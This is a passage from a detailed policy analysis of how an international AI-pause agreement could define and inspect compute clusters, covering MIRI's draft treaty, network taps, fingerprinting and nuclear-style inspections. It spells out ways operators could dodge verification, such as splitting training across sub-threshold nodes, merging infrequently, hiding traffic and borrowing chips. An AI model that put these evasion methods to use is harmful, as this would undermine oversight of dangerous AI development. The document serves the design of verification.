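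The order had combined a cluster, meaning a set of connected servers, with the data center that houses it, while Baker and colleagues keep the two separate. Without the co-location condition, two distant campuses could count as one cluster. The proposal still left some doubt about this because the draft regulation refers to "data center networking", while the department's summary refers only to "networking". An operator could argue that 700 miles of fiber between campuses is not data-center networking.

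The Commerce Department had not finalized its rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no final version of the rule is known.

### MIRI's covered chip cluster

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The basic unit for inspections is the covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Chips in different machines belong to the same cluster if they meet any one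 of these conditions:

- they are physically co-located
- the combined bandwidth between their servers is greater than 25 Gbit/s
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

A cluster had to meet every condition in the executive order but needs to meet only one in MIRI's draft, so each added condition makes MIRI's definition broader instead of narrower. MIRI's size limit is also about 6,300 times lower, so three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building would count.

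The consequences are also heavier. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, as long as nobody combined them or rotated them among sites to avoid monitoring.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly based on how long a run would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals own them. The 25 Gbit/s limit is higher than internet speeds outside data centers, so ordinary users would not exceed it by accident.

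But an operator training a model at several sites can stay below 25 Gbit/s by merging their copies of the model only every few dozen steps. MIRI's joint-use condition legally makes these sites one cluster, but inspectors would have to prove that the sites were working together.

### Why MIRI added a memory limit

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to find out how much training an operator could do with groups of chips below MIRI's limit. He calls each group a node. In his main scenario, the nodes have 100 Mbit/s internet connections with a 100-millisecond delay, and a run can last up to 740 days. The simulator estimates

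useful operations = operations performed × η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

Each η is the fraction of the work that remains useful after one kind of loss. Merging the copies infrequently (η_H) wastes about 2–10% of the work, and compressing the updates (η_comp) wastes 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned different things (η_rep, which ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15). The last factor applies only when several nodes share one copy of the model and compress the traffic between its layers.

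The simulator then applies a penalty if the model is too small for the amount of training. The adjusted figure is the amount of computing an efficient single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

| Useful operations | Nodes | Chips per node | Hardware cost | Adjusted for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 16 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
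| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Evasion is cheap near MIRI's ban of 10^24 operations, but at larger scales its cost grows much faster than its benefit. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 useful operations costs over 120 times as much but is equivalent to only about 3.3 times as much efficient training.

The two middle rows show configurations that use a gap in MIRI's original definition, which limited computing speed but not memory. An A100 can have the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 but is about a third as fast. A node of 50 A100s is therefore just under the limit, at 15.8 H100-equivalents, but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. The extra memory lets each node train a larger model by itself.

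MIRI announced a fix in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. At the 14 bytes per parameter used for the checkpoint estimates, that much memory holds a model with 91 billion parameters. Rahman also gives 91 billion as the maximum, compared with about 240 billion without the limit. To stay under the limit, the operator must either train a model that is too small for the run or divide a larger one among several nodes.

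According to MIRI's announcement, the effect would be nearly double the cost for frontier-scale models and five times as many nodes. Rahman's full report also gives about five times as many nodes, but estimates that a 10^25 run would cost only about 50% more. The two cost figures may refer to different sizes of run. A government could afford either increase, so the number of nodes probably matters more. Each additional node needs a location, equipment and maintenance, which gives neighbors, suppliers and staff more chances to notice.

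That argument is weaker for small runs. MIRI's announcement refers to tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. Rahman's largest configuration has 4,706 nodes. His 10^25 run uses 34, and five times that is 170. A government could probably staff 170 sites with people it trusted. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against states.

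The estimates are also more reliable for small runs. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and even Covenant-72B took only about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. He also assumes that the operator has enough fresh training data and that no node runs late or fails. The two-node result is close to what researchers have already done, but the 10^26 estimate is speculative.

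### Three cases

The following invented cases show how the definitions differ. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers.

The first operator has one campus with 120,000 H100s in four equal buildings, joined by very fast links. The second has 60,000 H100s on each of two campuses 700 miles apart, connected by a dedicated 1.6 Tbit/s fiber link. Each of these operators has a total speed of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. The third has 500 nodes in rented commercial spaces, each with 50 A100s and a 100 Mbit/s internet connection.

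| Definition | One campus | Two linked campuses | 500 small nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | One cluster, if the campus is a "single datacenter" | No cluster | No cluster |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | One cluster | One cluster, if the fiber is "data center networking" | No cluster |
| MIRI, original | One cluster | One cluster, and each campus would also count alone | One cluster, but only if inspectors prove joint use |
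| MIRI, with memory limit | One cluster | One cluster, and each campus would also count alone | Every node counts |

A co-location test is easy to apply because inspectors can see which machines are in the same place. But it misses the linked campuses, since each can perform only about 6 × 10^19 operations per second. If each building counts as a separate data center, it misses the single campus as well. The number format could reverse some of these results. Counting 8-bit operations would double the speeds and put each of the two linked campuses over the 2023 limit by itself.

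A bandwidth test covers the linked campuses because the connection between them is very fast. If the operator replaced the fiber with a 16 Gbit/s connection and merged the copies every 100 steps, the campuses would no longer count as one cluster under the Commerce proposal. Under MIRI's definition, each campus would still count on its own, but inspectors would need evidence of joint use to combine their computing totals.

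Lowering the bandwidth limit would not solve this. Rahman estimates that hardware for a distributed run of 10^25 useful operations costs $13 million with 1 Gbit/s connections, $31 million with 100 Mbit/s, $119 million with 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion with 10 Mbit/s. A limit would have to be well below 100 Mbit/s to be a serious obstacle, but the average US internet connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s. Even under the existing limit, unrelated sites could be counted as one, because most large data centers can exchange more than 25 Gbit/s over the public internet. The definition should therefore specify whether it counts only dedicated links or any connection the sites could use.

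The 500 nodes have a combined speed of about 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, less than a tenth of the threshold in either US definition. But over 740 days at 40% of peak, they would perform 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit in the three-campus example. Rahman's similar network of 625 nodes wasted about 85% of its work, so a model trained on the 500 nodes would be much weaker than 2 × 10^26 operations would normally produce. A legal limit on operations would normally count the wasted ones too.

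MIRI's joint-use condition describes the violation correctly, but an inspector at one node sees only 50 chips and some encrypted traffic. Rahman estimates that each node needs less than 40 Mbit/s, and the operator can vary the timing and route the data through other servers. The model itself might provide a clue, because one node can perform only about 4 × 10^23 operations in 740 days. A model trained with far more than that must have been trained partly on other machines, but the owner could say it had downloaded a public model and was adapting it.

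With the memory limit, inspectors no longer need to prove joint use, because each node of 50 A100s has over three times the permitted memory. The operator can comply by using 16 H100s per node, which puts each node exactly at both limits, but it would then need a smaller model or more nodes.

### Covering everything one company controls

Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company that cover all its relevant activities, so regulators do not have to decide which machines form a cluster. For inspections, this could mean including all the computing a company controls in one account, however far apart its sites are.

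Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains why model thresholds become outdated. Thresholds written before reasoning models appeared failed to capture them, because much of these models' improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. If developers start updating models continuously, it may become unclear where one model ends and the next begins.

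Both works discuss regulation in general, but their argument also applies to inspection perimeters. A company can change the connection between two campuses in an afternoon, while changing who owns them takes longer and leaves legal records. Chip owners are also easier to find than the chips themselves. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them, but the data centers it had located held only 15%. Epoch AI searched only for large data centers, so a broader search would narrow the difference.

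Supporters of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that training compute is a practical measure. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that it is closely related to a model's abilities and fairly easy to measure, and that using it automatically exempts smaller developers. A rule for large companies also needs some measure of size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way to decide which entities have which duties, and cites a vetoed California bill that used a training cost of $100 million. In the veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the governor asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead of its cost or compute.

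Lawfare describes another company-level approach, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all developers of the most advanced AI. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that it would stifle development. A rival government would have even less reason to trust it, since companies from the inspected country would help run it.

The hardest part of defining a perimeter is deciding who controls a computer. One company may own the chips, a second may run the building, and a third may rent the machines and train the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. A rule that adds up each provider's computing would miss this, while adding up each customer's computing across providers could catch it, but only with the providers'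 records.

If the operator sold one of the linked campuses to a partner, that campus would also be counted separately, as with chemical plant sites. The 500 nodes could belong to 500 shell companies. A secret government project might not involve a company, so an agreement would have to treat ministries and armed forces as operators too.

Letting inspectors enter every site a company controls would also be too broad, because a large technology company has offices, research laboratories and ordinary data centers that have nothing to do with a suspected training run. Company control works better for deciding which records to require. The company would report all its chips and large training runs, and a separate rule would determine which buildings inspectors could enter.

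### Small operators and exemptions

The US definitions would have placed almost no burden on small organizations. The Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. But under the same definitions, an operator with 50,000 H100s might have had nothing to report.

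MIRI set its limits to exclude most household and personal use. Rahman thinks the added memory limit would be a small burden, because research workstations with four to eight GPUs and standard eight-GPU servers with 640 gigabytes would be exempt. Eight-GPU servers with A100s or H100s would be exempt, but newer ones would not. According to Rahman's hardware list, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack has 192 gigabytes of memory and is 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Eight of these chips have 1,536 gigabytes and amount to 18 H100-equivalents, which exceeds both limits. A university laboratory with one such server would have to register it and might have to move it to a declared facility.

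A fixed limit reaches smaller and smaller organizations as chips improve. A fixed limit on models likewise covers more of them over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. MIRI's draft lets its technical body change the limits, and raising them would help small laboratories.

At half their peak 16-bit speed, sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations. Working together, 500 such groups could do it in four years if they lost no efficiency. If the exemption limit were 64 chips, an operator would need only 125 groups. The risk from an exemption thus depends on how many exempt groups one operator can collect unnoticed.

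Lowering the limit further may not help, because authorities have to find the chips first. Scher and colleagues expect that groups of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to locate but that groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. It concludes that finding hidden sites will become unworkable sooner than tracking new chips will. A strict limit on small clusters would therefore mostly burden honest owners unless authorities also had sales records.

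*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. His objection is strong for ordinary PCs but weaker for AI chips, because one company makes almost all of the most advanced processors and three make the high-bandwidth memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

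MIRI's draft uses the same limit for registration and inspection, and separating the two could reduce the burden. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving out computing that could not support a large training run, to spare small users and save inspectors' time. Nuclear safeguards are a precedent, since they have separate rules for small laboratories. With separate limits, a laboratory with one new eight-GPU server could register its serial numbers and keep the machine where it is. Inspectors would visit if the records suggested that one buyer controlled hundreds of similar servers.

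## Putting the boundary at the network links

Under MIRI's joint-use condition, inspectors have to prove that two sites are working together, and the best evidence is on the cables between them. Inspectors and an operator could agree on a group of chips, called an island, and put a network tap on every cable leading out of it. These cables, rather than a fence, would define the perimeter, although it would still take guards and cameras to make sure that the island has no other connections.

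No known AI agreement requires such taps. Cankaya's draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has the fullest plan for them and also includes the memory challenges described earlier.

### From traffic to evidence

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model running on the island. The question arrives over a fiber, the chips generate an answer, and the answer leaves over the same fiber. Evidence of this work builds up in five steps:

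1. The tap divides the passing traffic into slices and calculates a fingerprint of each one. It has no information about where one question ends and the next begins.
2. The tap sends the fingerprints to the inspectors, who store them. The operator receives an identical copy and can check that nothing else was sent.
3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it exactly, and may also list what each slice contains.
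4. Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random and ask for the data behind them.
5. The operator loads that data into sealed computers inside the data center. They check it against the fingerprints, re-run the declared work and report little more than whether the results agree.

The operator commits to a complete record before learning which parts the inspectors will choose. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

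1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. The number of checks is the same for a data center of any size, but the amount of work an operator could hide grows with the data center. In one with 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is as much as 200 chips can do.

The taps record only what crosses the boundary, so a secret job whose results stay inside leaves little trace. Inspectors have to find it indirectly, by using the compute accounting described earlier to check whether the declared work left the chips time for anything else.

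### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A tap has access to all data that enters or leaves the island, so the operator will worry that the inspectors' device leaks secrets, and the inspectors will worry that the operator has tampered with it. Neither side can prove that a chip made by the other has no hidden functions.

Cankaya and four colleagues propose a way around this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their gateway device sits between the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic and the network that carries it to the servers. The inspectors' processor calculates the fingerprints, and the operator's processor forwards them on a fixed schedule. Each side watches the other's output through optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber and contain no electronics. The operator can recalculate every fingerprint, and the inspectors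 can confirm that the operator forwarded them unchanged.

An operator could also hide signals in traffic it is allowed to send, which the gateway makes harder but can't completely prevent.

Fingerprints can reveal secrets if the slices are too small. A language model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 possibilities. If every slice held one token in a predictable format, inspectors could calculate all 200,000 fingerprints in advance and use them to look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each fingerprint over many messages.

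They also estimate the cost of storing the traffic. A data center with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second and sending each token in a 200-byte message, sends out 40 gigabytes per second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store a year of traffic would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center, and compression would reduce that cost considerably.

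### The cost of taps at the edge

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimated the edge traffic of 256 H100 GPUs serving customers at full capacity. The GPUs are in 32 servers. Based on figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, six servers process the customers' prompts and 26 write the answers, at 14,800 tokens per second each. Every token leaves in its own message with labels such as the model's name, which brings it to about 250 bytes. The outgoing traffic is

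26 servers × 14,800 tokens/s ≈ 385,000 tokens/s

385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gbit/s.

The prompts add only about 1.8 MB/s. A data center with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such groups, so its edge traffic would be about 600 Gbit/s.

This is the minimum for a data center that serves only text, and real sites also send backups, datasets and other files. Cankaya therefore priced taps for 100 times as much traffic, or 60 Tbit/s. They would need about 150 FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire for a particular task) and 300 optical transceivers:

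150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

Colossus 1, a data center with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01%.

The estimate covers only parts, not installation or the guards who would prevent the operator from laying another cable. The factor of 100 is also a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of a real AI data center. But even if the parts cost 100 times as much, they would add only about 1%, so their price is unlikely to determine whether states accept edge taps.

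### How large an island has to be

An island of a few hundred chips can be enough to serve a model. The chips working on an answer exchange a lot of data, but they can all be inside the same island, so that only prompts, answers, files and management traffic cross the taps. A building with 10,000 chips would have about 40 islands of 256.

A large training run doesn't fit in such a small island, because all its chips contribute to the same gradient. Inspectors can draw the island around the whole cluster or tap some of the internal traffic as well.

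A whole-cluster island that only does training has very little edge traffic. The trillion-parameter run in the earlier example takes in about 51 Mbit/s of text and sends out little besides checkpoints and logs, so a steady stream of several gigabits per second would stand out. But the inspectors would see almost nothing of the training itself, so they would depend heavily on re-running parts of it.

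Internal taps would give inspectors more evidence. Cankaya estimates the cost of these taps separately for the network that connects chips to storage and the network that connects chips to each other.

| Traffic | What inspectors would record | Cost, as a share of the data center | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Fingerprints of everything | Under 0.01% | Work whose results stay inside |
| Storage | Fingerprints of everything | About 0.3–0.5% | Extra use of a model that is already loaded |
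| Between chips, over optical fiber | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% | Traffic over copper cables and inside TPU pods |

Recording everything that chips send each other is impractical. The training network of one 256-GPU group can carry about 205 Tbit/s, around 270,000 times the group's estimated edge traffic. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fiber and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen splitter at a time to a recorder, so that any transfer might be sampled. The equipment to record 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 for a group that costs $12 million.

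Supply may be a bigger problem than price. Cankaya puts the world's current stock of AI compute at the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Monitoring all of it with one optical switch per group would take about 59,000 switches, and manufacturers made roughly 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with edge taps, adding storage taps within about a year, and building up production for the rest over several years.

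Optical taps also miss traffic that travels over copper. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 GPUs with copper cables, and a planned version connects 576. To tap copper, inspectors would need modified switches or signal repeaters from the manufacturers, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production could start. Baker and colleagues likewise think tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult.

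Cankaya writes that a 576-GPU rack could pretrain a model that counts as frontier today. That claim seems too strong for the largest runs. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, the speed assumed earlier for recent chips, the rack would need five and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. If its chips were five times as fast, it would still need more than a year, but it could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about 40 days. A single rack is therefore a serious gap for an agreement with a low limit.

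Google's TPU pods leave a larger gap. A pod can have more than 9,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 130 days at the same assumed speed. If inspectors tapped only the links between pods, they could miss the entire run. The links inside a pod are partly optical, but they are hard to tap because each fiber carries light in both directions and has little light to spare for a splitter.

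Other fibers can have this problem too. A splitter diverts perhaps 5% or 10% of the light, and a link with a weak signal may then fail more often. A technical assessment by Amodo Design, an engineering company, compares several types of tap, mainly on lost light, reliability and delay. According to Cankaya, the company is still investigating whether splitters work at the speeds of current links. The answer will largely determine whether inspectors can sample internal traffic soon or have to rely on edge taps.

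### One run across several islands

Suppose the north and south campuses from the treaty comparison, 700 miles apart with 40,000 chips each, train a trillion-parameter model together. Each campus is its own island. Gradients constantly pass between them, so useful results cross both boundaries.

In the public discussion of Cankaya's draft, a commenter asked whether the system would have to forbid pretraining runs that span multiple sites, since inspectors couldn't be sure that the data wasn't also going to unmonitored chips. The commenter suggested monitoring both sites instead and requiring the fingerprints of data leaving one to match those of data entering the other. Cankaya replied that future campuses will probably be large enough to make multi-site pretraining unnecessary, but that if someone insisted on it, inspectors could treat each campus as a separate unit and sample the fibers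 between them at random.

#### Forbidding multi-site runs

Inspectors could easily enforce a ban on runs that exchange full gradients. Cankaya's method gives about 120 Gbit/s of edge traffic for a 40,000-chip campus serving customers at full capacity. Exchanging full gradients would add 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction, which inspectors would notice from the volume alone.

If the campuses merged their copies of the model every 100 steps, they would need only 16 Gbit/s, or as little as 0.7 Gbit/s with strong compression. The lower figure is about 0.6% of the customer traffic. Inspectors would have to look at the contents of the traffic, and about 500 random samples would give them a 95% chance of finding part of a merge. This assumes that they could recognize it and that the operator couldn't pass it off as permitted data.

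Physically limiting bandwidth is another way to enforce a ban. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits affected training and inference differently, so a suitable limit might block one and allow the other. But between campuses, a limit low enough to prevent a merge that uses 0.7 Gbit/s would also cut off almost all the customers.

A ban would also have drawbacks. It would have forbidden the way Google trained Gemini 2.5, and its drafters would have to specify whether other sites may generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning. The commenter also worried that the operator couldn't move a finished model to a data center better suited to serving it. That problem seems solvable, because the operator could declare a single 2-terabyte transfer and inspectors could check it.

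#### Matching what leaves with what arrives

Comparing fingerprints takes little bandwidth, even for the 1.6 Tbit/s link. If each 32-byte fingerprint covers a megabyte, the stream produces 200,000 fingerprints per second, or 6.4 MB/s. At Cankaya's prices, the 16 FPGAs needed to cover both directions at both ends would cost $80,000.

Keeping the original data costs more. The two directions together carry about 35 petabytes a day, or 3,100 petabytes in 90 days. Storing all of it would cost about €56 million at the drive prices in the gateway proposal. That is still a small fraction of the roughly $3.8 billion that two such campuses would cost at Cankaya's price per GPU.

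Small network errors would cause mismatches between the lists at the two ends of the link. With 9,000-byte packets, the link carries about 22 million packets per second in each direction. If the network lost and resent one packet in a billion, there would be about 1,900 mismatches a day in each direction. The agreement would need a rule for explaining these mismatches, and a cheater would try to make its own changes fit that rule.

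Matching would stop an undeclared third site from adding its work to the run along the cable, because the added data would have no matching fingerprint at the first campus. But it wouldn't reveal whether the operator was copying the data to a hidden data center. The operator could install an optical splitter on the cable, just as the inspectors do, and send part of the light there. The data would still reach the second campus unchanged, so every fingerprint would match.

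A hidden site that had the starting checkpoint and received both campuses' gradients could apply each update itself. It would end up with the finished model after doing almost none of the computation.

To rule this out, inspectors would have to secure the whole cable. Long routes need amplifiers to boost the signal. With one every 100 kilometers, a 1,127-kilometer route would have about 11 equipment huts, each with power and access to the fiber. Inspectors would have to seal or guard every hut and check the cable between them. Measuring the light could reveal a splitter added after the first measurement, but might not reveal one the operator had already installed.

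Encryption could make a copy useless if only the inspectors' devices had the key. The operator would probably refuse, because the inspectors' government could then tap the cable and read the entire run.

#### Sampling the link at random

Sampling addresses a different problem, which is whether the traffic belongs to the declared run. Recording 0.01% of the 1.6 Tbit/s stream would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day in each direction, enough to fill a large hard drive about every two weeks.

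Checking a sample takes much more work than recording it. Each number in a campus's gradient depends on everything the campus did in that step, so inspectors would have to repeat all of it:

40,000 chips × 10 s ≈ 111 chip-hours.

Inspectors would also need the exact weights at the start of the sampled step. If the operator had saved only a checkpoint every 100 steps, inspectors would have to repeat 50 steps on average at both campuses, which takes about 11,000 chip-hours. For 300 samples, that would be about 2% of the computing in the whole 90-day run. The operator could avoid most of this by keeping the gradients that the campuses exchanged since the last checkpoint, at most about 400 terabytes. Inspectors could then apply those updates directly and repeat only the sampled step.

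Infrequent merging makes recording easier but checking harder. Inspectors could fingerprint an entire 16 Gbit/s stream, and the operator could store 90 days of it for less than €1 million. But each merge reflects 100 steps of work at a campus, so checking one merge takes about 11,000 chip-hours.

Matching and sampling together would suit a limit on the size of a training run. A hidden copy adds no computing to the declared run, so inspectors could add up the work of the two campuses without guarding the cable. The cable matters much more for a rule about who may use a model or train it further. A copy at an undeclared site might itself violate such a rule, and the taps at both campuses would not detect it.

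### Encryption, false alarms and unreported sites

Encryption is usually manageable because the operator normally holds the keys, so it can store them with the traffic and provide them when inspectors ask for a sample. But some hardware hides the keys even from the data center's operator, which some cloud customers want for privacy, and data encrypted this way can't be decoded later. Cankaya notes that most internal AI networks are unencrypted today but that Nvidia plans to encrypt more of its hardware's traffic. An agreement may therefore have to forbid encryption that hides keys from the operator on tapped links.

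False alarms are harder to deal with. If an operator's data matches its fingerprint but re-running the work gives a different output, the operator may have lied, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Suppose inspectors check 3,200 records a day and 0.1% of honest records fail because of technical faults. They would get about three false alarms a day, as many failures as they would expect from an operator that misreported 0.1% of its work. Cankaya wants the parties to measure normal error rates before the system starts and agree on how to investigate failures, but doesn't specify the investigation procedure.

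One commenter objected that exact re-running would require controlling all the software involved, because a single unpredictable component could change the result. Cankaya replied that inference generally gives identical results under fixed conditions, citing tests on different hardware. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya also treats training as a separate problem, and suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This is a serious limitation for a perimeter meant to detect forbidden training runs. It also weakens the case for sampling the link between two campuses, because inspectors would need to reproduce the gradients sent over it in order to check them.

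Taps also can't help at a data center the inspectors don't know about. Another commenter argued that the plan needs chip tracking that both sides trust, because a government and its companies could build secret sites together. Cankaya agreed but left the problem out of the proposal, describing it as more political than technical. Because taps miss undisclosed sites, a network boundary can't replace the chip registries in MIRI's draft agreement. Inspectors could use a registry to check whether the islands contain all the chips they should.

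### What engineers have built so far

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has deployed 60 devices that copy and timestamp trading traffic, and companies sell taps for links of up to 400 Gbit/s. These products show that recording fast traffic is practical, but inspection equipment would also have to be acceptable to two rival governments, a requirement that exchanges don't face.

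The closest published test for AI inspections is Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*. Engineers sent artificial traffic over a 400 Gbit/s link to a server with a 32-core processor, which calculated a fingerprint for each packet. The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but fell behind at 512 bytes and below. A specialized network processor reached only about 162 Gbit/s. The company next plans to try FPGAs, the type of chip that Cankaya's cost estimates depend on.

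Small packets matter because, in Cankaya's edge calculation, each token leaves in its own 250-byte message. Putting ten or more tokens in each message, which the gateway proposal recommends to prevent guessing, would also help with speed.

The choice of fingerprint function is another difficulty. The two types that were fast enough with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key. The operator needs that key to check that the tap isn't leaking anything, but with at least one of the two types, AES-GMAC, anyone who has the key can construct different data with the same fingerprint. An operator could then replace its records after the fact. BLAKE3, which doesn't need a secret key, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

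Amodo Design has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Progress on the larger system is slower. *Fides*, an open-source software model of a fingerprinting tap, cites a status report in which Amodo Design listed 17 areas of engineering work and rated only four as active.

The gateway device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly one-twentieth of the edge traffic they expect from 256 GPUs. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The sealed checking computers and the random sampling of internal fibers are also proposals, and there is no known test of matching fingerprints between two data centers.

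## Inspecting several linked data centers at the same time

Network taps that two rival governments trust may be years away. Until then, inspectors would have to check linked data centers in person. A single team visiting them in turn would give the operator time to move work to a site the team had already left. Nuclear inspectors have handled a similar problem since the 1980s by visiting several plants at once or arriving at random times. Both methods should work well for counting chips, but inspectors would need extra measures to catch a training run that the operator can move before they get inside.

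### Borrowing between nuclear plants

Suppose a company's records list 100 fuel assemblies (bundles of rods that go into a reactor) at plant A and 80 at plant B. The company has secretly removed 10 from plant A. It trucks 10 from plant B to plant A before inspectors arrive there on Monday, and trucks them back before the inspectors reach plant B on Thursday. The inspectors count 100 and 80, so nothing seems missing. This trick is called borrowing. If inspectors counted both plants on the same day, they would find 170 assemblies instead of 180.

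To catch this, the IAEA inspects two or more facilities simultaneously. The facilities may be of the same kind, such as two reactors that use the same fuel, or handle the material at different stages, such as a fuel plant and the reactors it supplies.

The IAEA tried simultaneous inspections in Canada for four years in the 1980s, at many reactors and four plants that handled loose uranium. Sanborn and Lu report in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* that inspectors took stock of all these facilities at about the same time. This let them treat the facilities as one accounting area and stop checking shipments between them. Those checks would have taken 250 to 1,000 inspector-days a year, while the simultaneous visits added only eight. When schedules didn't line up, inspectors used temporary measures such as unannounced visits.

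A 1989 trial in South Korea covered a fuel plant and the eight reactors it supplied, and halved the inspection work at the plant. Only two of the reactors had fresh fuel at the time, which made coordination easier. In 1987, the analyst Petit had rejected the whole approach because he thought simultaneous inspections at many facilities were impractical. The Canadian trial is good evidence against his view for stocktaking that everyone plans in advance, but weak evidence about surprise visits.

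An operator could use the same trick to hide missing AI chips. If it had secretly sent 5,000 chips to an undeclared site, it could truck in racks from another campus before each count. Simultaneous counts would expose this, and so would a list of serial numbers, because the borrowed chips would appear on it twice. The list is cheaper, as long as the operator can't forge the numbers. A 2017 IAEA guide to fuel fabrication plants describes altering serial numbers as one way to conceal missing fuel assemblies, so inspectors would probably need seals as well.

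A nuclear operator hiding a shortfall borrows material before inspectors arrive, while an operator hiding a forbidden training run wants to move the evidence out. Over a fast link, that can take about 20 minutes.

### Random visits and mailbox declarations

At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can replace simultaneous inspections with short-notice random inspections. These rely on mailbox declarations, operating data that the operator files almost as events happen. The procedure has four steps:

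1. The operator records each item that arrives or leaves production and sends the record to a secure electronic mailbox. It can't change the record afterward.
2. It keeps the item on site for an agreed holding time.
3. Inspectors choose dates at random and arrive with little or no notice.
4. They open the mailbox and check a sample of the items against the records.

As with the fingerprints from network taps, the operator commits to its records before it knows whether anyone will check them. In the borrowing example, plant B would have to declare that 10 assemblies had left, or risk a visit while they were missing.

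Early trials ran into practical problems. At a General Electric fuel plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990, inspectors came on two hours' notice, but there was no mailbox and they couldn't cover everything that passed through the plant. A 1993 trial at a Westinghouse plant added a mailbox. Staff filed declarations every day, and inspectors made eight unannounced visits in six months, mostly straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office, according to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*. Sanborn and Lu call this trial largely successful, although a small share of items left the plant before anyone could check them. At a Swedish plant in 1995 and 1996, inspectors could reach the production area within 30 minutes but couldn't afford to take enough samples.

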